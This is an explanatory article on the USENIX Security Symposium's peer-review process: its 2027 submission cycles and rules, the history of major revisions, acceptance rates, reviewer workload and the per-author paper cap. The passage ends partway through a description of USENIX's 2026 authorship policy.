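# How the USENIX Security Symposium reviews papers: submission cycles, reviewer load and machine-learning submissions

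## How a submission is reviewed, from registration to publication

The USENIX Security Symposium is an annual academic conference on the security and privacy of computer systems and networks. USENIX, the Advanced Computing Systems Association, sponsors it and publishes its proceedings. The 36th edition takes place in Denver on 11–13 August 2027. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026) count it among the field's top four venues, alongside IEEE S&P, ACM CCS and NDSS, in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, a study of ethics review at security conferences. A different pair of program co-chairs runs the review for each edition. Vice co-chairs help the co-chairs supervise the program committee, the researchers from universities, companies and government who read the submissions and decide on them.

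Computer scientists treat a conference paper as a finished publication. A German Research Foundation report, cited in *Beyond Journals* (2026), identified computing as the only field where conferences carry more weight than journals. Researchers publish at a conference first and only sometimes write a journal version, according to the essay *Journals for Certification, Conferences for Rapid Dissemination* (2011), so the symposium's review is often the only formal check a piece of work gets. The essay adds that conference reviewers rarely check proofs as thoroughly as journal reviewers do, and that page limits and fixed deadlines make serious revision difficult.

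The 2027 edition has two submission cycles, each a complete round of deadline, review and decision. USENIX's call for papers sets these dates:

| Step | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | 18 August 2026 | 19 January 2027 |
| Paper | 25 August 2026 | 26 January 2027 |
| Artifacts (code and data) | 28 August 2026 | 29 January 2027 |
| Early rejection | 6 October 2026 | 9 March 2027 |
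| Rebuttal | 5–12 November 2026 | 8–15 April 2027 |
| Decision | 3 December 2026 | 6 May 2027 |
| Shepherd approval | 15 December 2026 | 18 May 2027 |
| Final paper | 14 January 2027 | 3 June 2027 |

### Registration and conflicts of interest

Registration for Cycle 1 closed on 18 August, a week before the paper was due. By then the authors had to enter the title, the full list of authors, a provisional abstract and the paper's topics on HotCRP, the reviewing website. They could change only the abstract afterwards. Each author also supplies an ORCID, a permanent identifier for researchers, and must personally confirm the submission terms by the paper deadline. If any author fails to confirm them, the paper is not reviewed unless the authors have explained an exceptional absence to the chairs. The chairs also enforce a limit on papers per author.

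USENIX fixes the author list this early because of conflicts of interest. Authors name the reviewers with whom they have a conflict, and those reviewers take no part in evaluating or discussing the paper. Someone added to the author list in October could be a close colleague of a reviewer who had already read the paper. In its call for 2026, USENIX said it was making registration the new, earlier cut-off to prevent such "retroactive" conflicts.

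Under the 2027 rules, a reviewer has a conflict with an author if the two shared an institution within the past two years, or collaborated or published together in the current year or the two before it. A supervisor and a former student have a conflict for life. Shared grants, funding ties and close personal relationships also count. The 2026 rules also covered anyone who could identify the authors, for instance from an earlier conversation about the work, but USENIX dropped that rule for 2027. USENIX forbids authors from declaring a false conflict to keep a competitor away from their paper, and the chairs can delete such declarations.

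Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the rules work. USENIX published a statement after emails circulated accusing a group of reviewers of hiding conflicts or colluding, with supposed reviewer assignments from the 2022 to 2024 editions attached. Chairs without conflicts examined review patterns, scores, discussions and bids (reviewers' stated preferences for papers) and found no evidence of misconduct. They attributed the clusters of people reviewing one another to specialisation, since researchers who work on fuzzing (automated testing of software with unexpected inputs) mostly review other fuzzing researchers. They also acknowledged that chairs routinely discover undeclared conflicts and spend substantial time on them after each deadline. The investigators came from the symposium's own leadership, and outsiders cannot repeat the check because the review records are confidential.

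### The paper and its artifacts

The authors uploaded the paper on 25 August, with at most 13 pages of main text in USENIX's template. References and appendices can be any length at this stage, but reviewers need not read the optional appendices.

Review is anonymous on both sides. Authors leave their names off the paper, refer to their own earlier work in the third person and remove identifying details from any website they link to. The chairs can reject a paper that reveals who wrote it, even partway through review. However, USENIX lets authors post a preprint and give talks about the work during review, and asks them only to avoid publicity that seems designed to tell reviewers who they are. A reviewer who searched for the title might well find the names, so anonymity depends a good deal on reviewers not looking.

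The chairs can desk-reject a submission, without a full review, for any reason they consider necessary. The call mentions severe editorial problems, insufficient quality, fabricated references and poor fit with the symposium, and machine-learning papers have their own scope rules. The ban on fabricated references is part of the AI policy, which lets authors use AI tools but holds them responsible for all generated text, code, data and citations as if they had written them themselves. USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) links to an open-source checking program called hallucinator, which the chairs planned to run on submissions, and encourages authors to run it first.

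Every paper must also have an Open Science appendix. It lists the artifacts needed to evaluate the main contributions, such as source code, datasets and models, and gives reviewers anonymous links to them. Authors who cannot share an artifact, for example because of a licence or because attackers could use it, must explain why. For 2026, the artifacts were due with the paper. For 2027, USENIX gave authors three more days, until 28 August, to anonymise and upload the files, but they could not change the paper or its links during that time. The files are then frozen and must stay online until the deadline for shepherd approval.

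### Two rounds of review

Early rejections went out on 6 October, six weeks after the paper deadline. The 2027 call gives this date, which shows that a first round still filters papers, but it doesn't include a rule for deciding which ones to reject. Davide Balzarotti and Wenyuan Xu, the co-chairs for 2024, wrote in their message in the proceedings from USENIX (2024) that a paper was rejected after the first round if neither of its first two reviewers supported it. That rule may not apply in 2027. In the corresponding message from USENIX (2023), Joseph Calandrino and Carmela Troncoso reported that 51% of new submissions advanced to the second round.

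Early rejection saves reviewers' time and lets authors improve the paper and send it elsewhere two months sooner. But a good paper may be rejected because it happened to get two unsympathetic reviewers, and its authors can't answer them because the rebuttal comes only after round two. AAAI, a large artificial-intelligence conference, provides some evidence on how often this happens. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) reports that AAAI 2021 gave 7,133 papers two reviews each and rejected the 2,615 (37%) for which both reviewers recommended rejection with high confidence. A natural experiment suggested that such a paper would have had a 2.9% chance of eventually being accepted. That error rate is low, but it can't be assumed to hold for security conferences.

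AAAI required high confidence from both reviewers and filtered out a smaller share of its papers than USENIX Security did in 2023, so the symposium's filter may well reject more good papers. Neither chairs' message has a comparable figure.

Reviewers also seem to find faults more readily than merits. Security reviewers interviewed for *Flawed, but like democracy we don't have a better system* named 16 criteria for evaluating a paper but 52 "red flags" for rejecting one, and they described the red flags much more concretely. The 2024 rule partly offset this tendency, since one critic alone could not stop a paper in round one.

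Papers that are not rejected in round one get additional reviews in round two. In 2023 and 2024, authors also had to submit the reviews from earlier rejections and explain how they had dealt with them. To avoid bias, the chairs showed reviewers this material only after they had written their own first opinions. USENIX's policies for 2025 made the earlier reviews optional, and the calls for 2026 and 2027 no longer mention them.

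### Rebuttal and discussion

Authors whose papers were still under review could respond to their reviews between 5 and 12 November. In 2024, an anonymous online discussion followed the written rebuttal, and in it reviewers could ask new questions and authors could clarify further points. The 2027 call lists only the rebuttal week.

A paper remains under review until its authors receive a decision or the co-chairs approve a withdrawal. Until then, USENIX treats submitting it to another venue as dishonesty or fraud, even if the reviews that authors read in November make rejection look likely.

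The reviewers then had three weeks to decide. They discuss papers in written comments on HotCRP, and in 2023 and 2024 the vice co-chairs guided these discussions. Each 2023 cycle also ended with a virtual committee meeting on the papers about which reviewers still disagreed, typically under 5% of submissions. The 2027 organisers still include vice co-chairs, but the call does not mention a meeting.

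### Ethics review

Reviewers judge the ethics of every submission along with its science. Security researchers can do harm by experimenting on live services, for example, or by publishing a vulnerability before anyone has fixed it. When reviewers raised a concern in 2023, two members of a research ethics committee examined the paper, its reviews and the reviewers' discussion. If they and the reviewers could not agree, every committee member without a conflict of interest joined the discussion. In 2024, the chairs assigned at least two members to each such paper. USENIX's page for the 2027 symposium still lists an ethics committee and its chair but doesn't explain how they work.

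People who had chaired such committees told Hantke and colleagues that the committees have no formal power to reject a paper. The members question the authors through HotCRP and make a recommendation, and the program chairs decide. A reviewer has to flag the paper first, which is the weakness of the process. Some interviewees worried that technically minded reviewers overlook ethical problems, and one suggested that the committee also check papers at random.

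The requirements for what authors must write about ethics have changed with each recent edition. In 2025 USENIX Security became the first of the four leading conferences to require an ethics section in every paper. Many authors missed the new rule, and Hantke and colleagues put the resulting rejection rate in the first cycle at over 20%, mainly because of missing sections. For 2026 USENIX asked for a separate appendix, by default an analysis of everyone the research or its publication might affect, and the chairs could desk-reject a paper for omitting the appendix or misnaming it. For 2027 USENIX strongly recommends the appendix but does not require it. Authors who say too little may be asked for more information, and USENIX expects established kinds of research to need only limited ethical analysis.

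There are arguments for both the mandatory and the voluntary version. More than half of the 20 researchers interviewed said that ethics sections helped them reflect on their work. Two junior researchers, however, admitted to copying text from other papers or having a language model write it, and a voluntary appendix should reduce such filler. But one argument for the mandate was that the most serious problems turn up in papers whose authors do not realise that ethics applies to them. Those authors are also the least likely to write a voluntary appendix.

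### Decision, shepherding and publication

Decisions for Cycle 1 were due on 3 December. There are three possible outcomes, now that USENIX has abolished the major revision:

- **Accepted:** the reviewers want no changes, or trust the authors to make them.
- **Accepted on shepherd approval:** the contribution is sufficient, but the reviewers want some changes, such as clarifications or an explicit discussion of limitations, that are highly unlikely to lower their opinion of the paper.
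- **Rejected:** the paper is not currently fit for publication at the symposium, and the reviews try to identify the major changes that could make it so.

Researchers cannot resubmit a rejected paper to Cycle 2 of the same edition, although they can register new papers for that cycle just weeks after the rejection.

A shepherd is a reviewer who checks that the authors make the required changes. Under USENIX's reviewing model for 2025, a paper's reviewers agree on one shepherd, who explains the reviewers' expectations to the authors in anonymous comments on HotCRP. The other reviewers can read these comments, and the shepherd can consult them. For 2027, the authors have until 15 December, twelve days after the decision, to obtain approval. Balzarotti and Xu (2024) reported in *Opening Remarks and Awards* that 99.3% of minor revisions, the nearest equivalent in that year's edition, were accepted.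 Major revisions still existed then, so the present rate could differ.

Acceptance also depends on the artifacts. A separate artifact evaluation committee verifies that authors have made public everything they can share. Under USENIX's 2026 call for artifacts, authors had to move their files to a permanent archive such as Zenodo (a page on the code-hosting site GitHub did not qualify), and the committee compared them with what reviewers had seen. A paper lost its acceptance if its authors withheld files without a satisfactory reason. Authors could also ask the committee to test whether the artifacts functioned and reproduced the paper's results, which remains optional for 2027.

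The final paper is due on 14 January 2027, just under five months after registration. It can have at most 20 pages, including references and appendices, and must name all sources of funding. At least one author must register for the symposium at full price and present the work. USENIX publishes Cycle 1 papers on its website after the January deadline and Cycle 2 papers on the symposium's first day. Cycle 1 authors who want their paper held until then can request an embargo by 11 February.

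## Submission cycles and the rise and end of major revisions

### Four deadlines, then three, then two

Through its 2018 edition, the symposium accepted submissions once a year. In June 2018 the USENIX board asked Nadia Heninger and Patrick Traynor, the program co-chairs for 2019, whether they would move to several deadlines. According to their message in the proceedings (USENIX, 2019), they studied IEEE S&P and three other conferences that had already made the change, consulted those conferences' chairs, and took a draft to the steering committee and then to an open meeting at the August 2018 symposium. They settled on four evenly spaced deadlines a year. Authors would have several chances to submit a paper when they felt it was ready, and reviewers would keep their usual two and a half months.

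The 2019 edition was a transition, with deadlines in November 2018 and February 2019. Only the 2020 edition had all four deadlines, which USENIX scheduled for May, August and November 2019 and February 2020. Rachel Greenstadt and Michael Bailey, the co-chairs for 2021, wrote in their message (USENIX, 2021) that they cut the number to three "to address reviewer fatigue" and to make more time for discussion. The symposium kept three deadlines through the 2024 edition and has had two since 2025.

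In its publication model for 2021, USENIX presented the new system as a response to the field's rapid growth. The organisers wanted to publish more strong research more efficiently. When a conference has one deadline a year, an author who misses it by a week must wait a year or go to a rival conference, and so is tempted to submit unfinished work.

Multiple submission deadlines reduced reviewers' free time. Four evenly spaced deadlines, each followed by two and a half months of reviewing, leave about two weeks between cycles. A schedule with three deadlines could be just as tight. For the 2024 edition, USENIX scheduled the autumn decisions for 1 February and the winter deadline for 8 February. Revised papers could also keep reviewers working after their terms ended. Members of the 2021 committee served until April 2021 but might have to judge revisions until November.

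USENIX gives no reason in its 2025 call for papers for reducing the number of cycles to two. Reviewer load is a likely reason, since submissions had risen by half in the previous year. The timetable suggests that making time for revisions may be another, because from 2025 authors had to revise their papers within the cycle. The revision period filled most of the six weeks between the Cycle 1 decisions on 11 December 2024 and the Cycle 2 deadline on 22 January 2025.

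### Revision as a second full review, 2019 to 2022

Several deadlines a year also made it practical to send a paper back for substantial work, because authors no longer had to wait a year to resubmit it. Heninger and Traynor borrowed five outcomes from journals: Accept, Minor Revision, Major Revision, Reject and Resubmit, and Reject. Minor revisions were changes to the text, which a shepherd checked. Major revisions required work that a shepherd could not reasonably supervise, such as additional experiments or case studies.

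For a major revision, the reviewers gave the authors a list of specific changes, and the authors could resubmit by either of the next two deadlines. The chairs tried to assign the same reviewers, who judged the revised paper against their own list. The paper still counted as under review while it was being revised, so authors who wanted to send it elsewhere had to withdraw it first. In 2019 reviewers could not ask for a second major revision, because the chairs wanted authors to have an answer within a reasonable time.

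Reviewers asked for major revisions of 48 papers from the first deadline, in November 2018. Authors resubmitted 38 of them in February, and the symposium eventually accepted 76% of those. The acceptance rate for revised papers rose to 86% in 2021 and was 85% in 2022, according to Kevin Butler and Kurt Thomas's message from USENIX (2022). Slides by the chairs of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (2021) show a similar rate there, with 36 revised papers accepted and 6 rejected (86% accepted).

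USENIX kept the major revision procedure through the 2022 edition, whose last deadline was 1 February 2022. The procedure was slow. Authors who received a major revision in that last cycle could resubmit in June at the earliest, and they presented the paper in August 2023, eighteen months after first submitting it. Each pair of chairs also remained responsible for the revisions they had requested, so they were still assigning reviewers and making decisions well into their successors' year.

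### What reviewers thought of the new system

Ananta Soneji, Adam Doupé and colleagues asked security reviewers about rolling deadlines and revision decisions in their 2022 interview study, *Flawed, but like democracy we don't have a better system*. They invited 70 of about 300 program committee members and interviewed 21, of whom 12 had chaired a committee. Doupé summarises the answers in a 2025 talk, *An Analysis of the Peer Review Process in Security*.

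Interviewees associated the new model with a more spread-out workload and shorter turnaround times, but also with exhaustion and too little time to write satisfactory reviews. They were more positive about revision decisions. Some felt they reviewed more fairly and wrote better reviews, and they liked being able to talk with authors. One said the model led to more constructive reviews. The talk also lists a tendency to focus only on how ready a paper is, and one chair's complaint about growing pains during the switch.

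These answers describe security conferences in general. The talk's timeline of changing review outcomes, from five options in 2018 to three in 2022, is for IEEE S&P. Doupé doesn't say how many interviewees held each opinion. More than half of them had been chairs, who may like a system they helped run more than ordinary reviewers do. The study appeared in May 2022, just before USENIX Security replaced the second full review with a quite different process.

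### Revision by agreement with a shepherd, 2023 and 2024

Joseph Calandrino and Carmela Troncoso, the co-chairs for 2023, wrote in the message from USENIX that they wanted to reduce uncertainty, time to publication and the load on reviewers. They renamed the decision "Accept Conditional on Major Revision" and put one shepherd in charge of it. Under the 2023 publication model from USENIX, it worked as follows:

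1. The reviewers agreed on a shepherd from among themselves, who wrote a summary of the required changes before the decision became final.
2. The authors and the shepherd discussed the changes in anonymous comments on HotCRP. The shepherd could drop or refine requirements if there was too little time or space, and the other reviewers could join in.
3. The shepherd could approve a draft at any point, up to ten days before the final-paper deadline of the next cycle.
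4. If the shepherd did not approve the changes, the paper was rejected. Extensions were rare.

Shepherds stayed anonymous because the chairs worried about bias and power imbalances. A junior reviewer negotiating with a well-known professor might otherwise be more lenient.

Authors no longer had to wait for another round of reviews. This mattered most in the last cycle of the year, when 56 papers met the requirements in time to appear in August 2023 instead of August 2024. Another 35 revisions from the 2023 edition took longer and appeared the following year.

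In 2023 the chairs also let reviewers request new experiments as a minor change instead of a major revision if the results were unlikely to alter the reviewers' opinion of the paper. USENIX reversed this for 2024, when minor changes could include missing results only if they required no additional experiments.

Shepherds approved 96% of the major revisions from the first two 2023 cycles. Those left over from 2022 still went through a second full review, and 86% were accepted. In their opening remarks for 2024, Balzarotti and Xu reported a success rate of 98.7% for major revisions, nearly the same as the 99.3% for minor ones.

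### Four or five weeks in 2025, none from 2026

For 2025, USENIX required authors to finish a major revision within the cycle in which they had submitted, so papers no longer passed from one cycle, or one pair of chairs, to the next. Authors had five weeks in Cycle 1, including Christmas and New Year, and four in Cycle 2. One shepherd still oversaw the changes and told them the result a week later. USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2024) asked authors to submit the reviewers' criteria word for word, an explanation of how they had met each, and a copy of the paper with the changes highlighted. But the reviewers' definition of a major revision still covered new experiments with uncertain outcomes, and four weeks is a short time to run an experiment, analyse it and rewrite a paper around the result.

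USENIX abolished major revisions for the 2026 edition and allowed at most two weeks of shepherding for small changes. It didn't explain the decision in the call. A plausible motive is that shepherds were spending weeks on a step that almost no paper failed, while the committee had more and more first submissions to read. The shorter deadlines of 2025 may also have left too little time for the kind of work that had justified major revisions.

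### Rescued papers or delayed acceptances

By 2023, 75% of the papers in the program had gone through a major revision, up from 59% in 2022. One reading is that revision rescued good but flawed papers that the committee would otherwise have rejected. The less flattering one is that reviewers already meant to accept most of these papers and merely made the authors wait. The chairs' figures help to choose between them:

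| Edition | Accepted without a major revision | Major revisions that succeeded | Overall acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 12% | 76% | 16% |
| 2021 | 9% | 86% | 19% |
| 2022 | 8% | 85% | 18% |
| 2023 | 8% of new submissions | 86% (from 2022), 96% (first two 2023 cycles) | 29% |
| 2024 | – | 98.7% | 17.6–19.1% |

The 12% for 2019 is a calculation from the chairs' counts: 84 of 697 submissions got in without a major revision.

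Major revisions could have a high success rate and still rescue papers that would otherwise have been rejected. Reviewers were supposed to offer a revision only if they saw a clear path to acceptance. Authors then knew exactly what to do, usually had months to do it, and faced rejection if they didn't, so most of them could be expected to succeed. The extra experiments may also have made the papers a good deal better.

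Still, the figures for 2019 to 2022 suggest that major revisions mainly delayed acceptance. The overall acceptance rate stayed between 16% and 19%, while the share of papers accepted without a major revision fell from 12% to 8%. Reviewers seem to have begun demanding major revisions of papers that they would have accepted with small changes in 2019. The comparison is rough, because only one batch of revisions could return in the 2019 edition and the average quality of submissions may have dropped as their number grew. The 2023 program also suggests delay. Without major revisions, it would have contained about 105 papers, or 7% of submissions, and it is hard to believe that the committee considered only 7% worth publishing.

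The 98.7% success rate for major revisions in 2024 is harder to reconcile with the idea that they rescued papers. USENIX defined major revisions as those needing changes too large or too unpredictable for reviewers to decide in advance whether the paper would be good enough. If the outcomes had been that uncertain, more than about one paper in eighty should have failed.

The success rate rose from 86% to 96% in 2023, but the reason is unclear. The chairs had just moved some of the easier experiments into the minor revision category, which should have left harder cases and lowered the rate. Talking to a shepherd may have helped authors understand what reviewers wanted, or shepherds may have found it difficult to reject papers after working with the authors for weeks.

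By 2024, a major revision had in effect become a delayed acceptance. Revision may still have improved the papers, but the chairs' reports don't compare drafts from before and after, so they don't show whether it did.

### Why 29% and 18% are not the same kind of number

The acceptance rates for 2023 (29%) and 2024 (between 17.6% and 19.1%) are not directly comparable, because the two pairs of chairs counted differently. For 2023, Calandrino and Troncoso divided the 422 papers in the proceedings by the 1,444 submissions reviewed that year. They warned that the change of procedure had inflated the result. The 2023 program held most of two years' revisions, because it included 104 papers that had received a major revision decision in the 2022 edition as well as 2023 revisions that shepherds had already approved under the faster process. The new procedure also reduced the number of submissions,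 since revised papers no longer re-entered the queue.

Balzarotti and Xu counted only papers submitted in the three cycles of 2024. In their message from USENIX, they reported 382 acceptances among 2,176 valid submissions, a rate of 17.6%. The rate would rise to 19.1% if all 35 revisions still in progress succeeded. In their opening remarks, they gave a range of 17.3% to 18.9% without showing the calculation.

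Removing the 104 papers from the 2022 edition and adding the 35 that appeared a year late puts 2023 on roughly the same footing. This leaves 353 papers, or about 24% of that year's reviewed submissions. The true rate is somewhat higher because the 1,444 submissions include revised papers from 2022. The different methods therefore explain at most about half of the drop, and a paper submitted to the 2024 edition did have a worse chance than one submitted the year before.

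### When a rejected paper may return

If a conference has several deadlines a year, authors can resubmit a rejected paper immediately and hope for more lenient reviewers. One former chair told Soneji and colleagues that it was hard to blame authors for gaming the system, because reviews are inaccurate enough for it to work. Since introducing multiple deadlines, USENIX Security has had waiting periods for resubmission, which it has gradually simplified.

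In 2019, a plain rejection barred a paper for a year, and a Reject and Resubmit barred it from the next two deadlines. In 2021 and 2022, a Reject and Resubmit barred it from only one. Calandrino and Troncoso merged the two kinds of rejection in 2023 and barred every rejected paper for one cycle. Authors could then request the same reviewers, which protected those who had fixed the problems from a new set of objections. At first, the one-cycle wait also applied across editions, so a paper rejected in the last cycle of 2024 could not be resubmitted until the second cycle of 2025.

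Since 2026, authors have not been allowed to resubmit a paper rejected in Cycle 1 to Cycle 2 of the same edition. The 2026 chairs let authors resubmit papers from either cycle of 2025. Authors rejected in Cycle 1 of 2025 had to wait almost a year between submissions, from September to the following August, while those rejected in Cycle 2 waited seven months.

The waiting period is harder on authors now that major revisions have ended. Suppose reviewers in Cycle 1 like a paper but want one more experiment, which could change its conclusions. In 2024 they would have asked for a major revision, and the paper would almost certainly have been accepted. Now they must accept it without the experiment or reject it, and a rejected paper must wait for the next edition or go to another conference.

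## Growing submissions, larger committees and the load on reviewers

### Submissions, reviewers and reviews, 2023 to 2025

The 2024 edition broke the submission record set in 2023. In their message from USENIX, Balzarotti and Xu counted 488 valid papers in the summer cycle, 946 in the autumn and 742 in the winter. The corresponding figures in the 2023 message from USENIX were 388, 531 and 525. Doupé quotes the chairs' totals for 2025 in his talk, and the front matter of that year's proceedings (USENIX, 2025) lists about 490 reviewers.

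| Edition | Submissions reviewed | Rejected for breaking the rules | Reviewers | Vice co-chairs | Reviews | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,444 | 83 (5.4%) | 285 | 5 | 5,241 | 27,656 |
| 2024 | 2,176 | 100 (4.4%) | 356 | 6 | 6,688 | 23,287 |
| 2025 | at most 2,035 | 350 (14.7%) | about 490 | 9 | – | – |

Submissions rose more steeply in 2024 than the table suggests, because the 2023 total of 1,444 papers includes revisions left over from 2022. There were about 121 of these, based on the 104 that were accepted and their 86% success rate. That leaves about 1,320 new papers in 2023, and the 2024 edition had 64% more.

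Growth slowed in 2025. Submissions, including those that broke the rules, rose 5%, from 2,276 to 2,385, and reviewers had fewer papers to read than in 2024. Part of the slowdown may come from the change to two cycles. A paper rejected in the summer of 2024 could be resubmitted that winter and counted twice, but a paper that reviewers rejected in Cycle 1 of 2025 could not be resubmitted in Cycle 2. The number of distinct papers may therefore have grown by more than 5%.

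### What the averages hide

The average reviewer wrote 18.4 reviews in 2023 and 18.8 in 2024. Over the same period, the average number of reviews per paper fell from 3.6 to 3.1, and the average number of reviewer comments fell from 19 to 11. Submissions had grown by half and the committee by only a quarter, so the chairs could hold each reviewer's load steady only if papers got fewer reviews on average.

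The committee may have read promising papers as carefully in 2024 as in 2023, even though the average number of reviews per paper fell. The averages include papers that were rejected early, probably after two reviews. The 51% of new papers that advanced in 2023 must then have received about five reviews each to produce that year's overall average. If papers in the second round of 2024 also received five, the lower average means that only a little over a third of submissions advanced, so the first round became harsher and the second hardly changed. If half the papers still advanced, each received about four reviews, one fewer than the year before.

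The total number of comments fell by 16%, even though there were 71 more reviewers and the 2024 process included an online discussion with authors. The change in comments per discussed paper also depends on the share of papers that reached round two, which the 2024 chairs didn't report. Assuming reviewers discussed only those papers, comments per paper fell from about 35 to 30 if the first round was harsher, or to 21 if half the papers advanced.

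The returning revisions make less difference. Even if each of the 121 revised papers took five reviews in 2023, new papers still averaged 3.5.

The work was also less evenly spread than the averages per reviewer suggest. Balzarotti and Xu reached 356 reviewers only after adding people in each of the three cycles, so anyone who served all year probably wrote more than the average of 18.8 reviews. In 2023 some members missed a cycle or couldn't finish their reviews, and colleagues took over, sometimes at short notice. At 3.1 reviews per paper, the autumn 2024 cycle required about 2,900 reviews, or eight per person if all 356 had already joined. The summer cycle required about half as many reviews.

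The number of papers per reviewer fell from six in 2024 to about four in 2025. If papers still received 3.1 reviews on average, each reviewer wrote about 13 reviews in 2025. The year had two cycles instead of three, so that is about six reviews per cycle, the same as in 2023 and 2024. The main benefit to reviewers seems to have been a longer break between cycles.

### The load at other conferences

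The NDSS symposium had a harder time. It received 1,311 valid submissions, up from 694 the year before, for 167 reviewers (NDSS, 2025). Christina Pöpper, a program co-chair, wrote that a committee of similar size cannot absorb a doubling of submissions without worse reviews or an untenable workload (NDSS, 2025). She suspected that the conference's move up Chinese rankings of publication venues had caused much of the increase, though she called this speculation.

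For comparison, slides from the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (2017) report 1,487 reviews of 419 papers, with 22 to 26 papers per reviewer.

| Conference | Submissions reviewed | Reviews per reviewer | Reviews per submission | Comments per submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2023 | 1,444 | 18.4 | 3.6 | 19 |
| USENIX Security 2024 | 2,176 | 18.8 | 3.1 | 11 |
| NDSS 2025 | 1,311 | 21.7 | 2.8 | 7 |
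| IEEE S&P 2017 | 419 | 24 | 3.5 | – |

USENIX Security reviewers thus had a lighter load in 2024 than IEEE S&P reviewers had in 2017, even though USENIX Security received about five times as many submissions. As the field grew, conferences handled the additional papers by enlarging their committees.

NDSS and IEEE S&P have both kept growing. The Internet Society's *Proceedings of the 2026 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium* (2026) records that NDSS reviewed 1,481 submissions and that its chairs assigned each person up to 10 reviews in the summer and up to 18 in the autumn. *Reviewing at S&P 2026*, by the reviewer mohannadcse, reports that IEEE S&P received 925 and 1,070 papers in its two cycles for 2026. The total of 1,995 is close to the number USENIX Security reviewed in 2025. Mohannadcse read 20 papers over the year, 14 in first rounds and 6 in second rounds.

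The four conferences together received 3,908 submissions in 2022, according to a statistics page at EURECOM. The latest counts for just three of them total nearly 5,900. Some papers are counted more than once, because many authors resubmit rejected work to another conference. IEEE S&P alone rejected more than 1,700 papers for its 2026 edition.

Conferences also share reviewers. Both NDSS co-chairs for 2025 are on USENIX Security's committee for that year. Doupé estimates that he has served on about 60 committees and reviewed about 800 papers. Even if a conference keeps its average at 18 reviews per member, some of those members may have already agreed to write 20 for another conference.

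### Recruiting and supervising more reviewers

The 2023 chairs invited previous authors and reviewers, as well as people who were recommended by colleagues or nominated themselves. Their successors put a self-nomination form online and chose candidates partly by matching their expertise to submission topics. The 2026 co-chairs called for applications in a notice that the conference directory MyHuiban reproduces.

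Self-nomination lets chairs find qualified people outside their own circle, and the committee grew by about 70% in two years while reviewed submissions grew by about 40%. But a larger committee probably includes more people who have never reviewed for a leading conference, though the chairs don't say how many in their messages. A larger committee also makes it harder to apply one standard, because a reviewer who reads six papers in a cycle sees well under 1% of what the committee is judging.

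More reviewers also need more supervision, so the 2023 chairs introduced vice co-chairs, who checked that submissions followed the rules, looked for reviewers who were struggling, and made sure that decisions came out of actual discussion. Each edition since has had roughly one for every 55 to 60 reviewers. In all three 2023 cycles, every review arrived in time for authors to respond to it. The chairs of the 285-member committee credited reviewers who stepped in for others. Lateness is a common problem in the field. One former chair in the interview study admitted to Doupé and colleagues that "quite often" they had not reviewed early, despite wanting to.

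Serving as vice co-chair also prepares people to become co-chair. Giancarlo Pellegrino held the post in 2023 and 2024 before becoming co-chair for 2025, and Ben Stock held it in 2025 before becoming co-chair for 2026.

None of this gives reviewers a reason to review well. Doupé and his colleagues recommended that conferences recognise and reward good reviewers. Pöpper also wants better incentives, along with larger review pools, stricter submission rules and new review models.

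### Rejecting papers that break the rules

Chairs can also reduce the load by sending fewer papers to reviewers. In 2025 they rejected 350 submissions for breaking the rules, 245 in Cycle 1 and 105 in Cycle 2. At 3.1 reviews per paper, this saved the committee about 1,100 reviews, or two per reviewer.

The saving in work was mostly a side effect of the new ethics requirement. Hantke and colleagues reported a rejection rate of over 20% in Cycle 1. If that is right, Cycle 1 had fewer than about 1,225 submissions, so Cycle 2 had at least 1,160 and a rejection rate of 9% or less. Authors evidently learned the rules quickly, and such a filter saves little work once they have.

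Rejecting papers for breaking the submission rules is also a poor filter for quality, because a strong paper can lack a required heading. Researchers will usually fix the problem and submit the paper again somewhere, which postpones the reviews or passes them to another committee. Chairs and vice co-chairs must also spend time checking that papers follow the rules. Making the ethics appendix voluntary for 2027 at least removed the requirement that the most people had failed to meet.

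Early registration helps the chairs more than the reviewers. It gives them an extra week to look for conflicts of interest and see what expertise the committee will need. It may also discourage a few speculative submissions, because authors must commit to a title a week ahead. However, authors can register a paper and never upload it, so the number of registrations doesn't reliably predict how many papers will need review.

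### Seven papers per author

The 2025 chairs found six people who were each named on 20 or more submissions, including one on 36 and another on 39. In the passage Doupé quotes, they wrote that at such volume it was "difficult not to question the nature and depth of the contributions".

For 2026, USENIX limited each author to seven papers per cycle. If an author exceeds the limit, the chairs keep the seven papers with the lowest submission numbers and reject the rest. Co-authors can therefore lose a paper, even their only one, because of a colleague's other submissions. Withdrawing one of the first seven afterwards does not bring the eighth back. If someone tries to get around the rule, for instance with a second HotCRP account, the chairs refer the case to the steering committee. The limit is unchanged for 2027. The chairs will count papers right after the paper deadline that year, so authors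 who have registered too many can still choose which to withdraw.

The cap probably does little to reduce reviewers' workload. The six authors' submissions add up to at least 155, though some papers are counted more than once if they wrote any together. At seven papers each per cycle, the cap would have allowed them 84 over two cycles. The difference is 71 papers, about 3% of the year's total. The cap would save more if many other authors regularly submit eight or more papers per cycle, but the chairs' quoted figures cover only the top six. The cap makes more sense as a way to discourage people from putting their names on papers they barely worked on.

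IEEE S&P tried a gentler approach in 2016, when it required anyone submitting more than three papers to attach all earlier reviews of any paper that another venue had considered. In 2017 it also required such authors to begin their titles with "BULK SUBMISSION:". Doupé's slides show that the conference accepted 53 of 378 papers without the label, or 14%. Since it accepted 60 of 419 overall, it must have accepted 7 of the 41 bulk submissions, or 17%. The numbers are small, but there is no sign in them that prolific authors were submitting weaker papers.

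Doupé objected to the USENIX cap in the same talk, under the heading "Limits on Science". He tried to estimate from public records which authors it would affect. In his slides he assumed a limit of 12 papers a year, although the published rule allows 14. At an acceptance rate of 17%, 12 submissions would produce about two publications, but he looked for authors with at least four to be cautious. The method is still rough, since someone with four accepted papers may have submitted only five.

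His more persuasive objection concerns what authors do when they reach the limit. They can delay a finished paper, which holds up the science and often the career of the student who did the work, or a senior author can take their name off it. Removing the name damages the review process because it also hides that author's conflicts of interest. A professor's close collaborator could review the paper without anyone noticing, and the publication would not create a conflict for later years. The student's CV would also suggest that they had worked without an adviser. Doupé proposed that authors state what each of them contributed, and raised the possibility of investigating authorship after publication.

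A year later, the USENIX board approved an authorship policy for all its research conferences. Under the policy from USENIX (2026), dated 29 June 2026, an author must meet three conditions:

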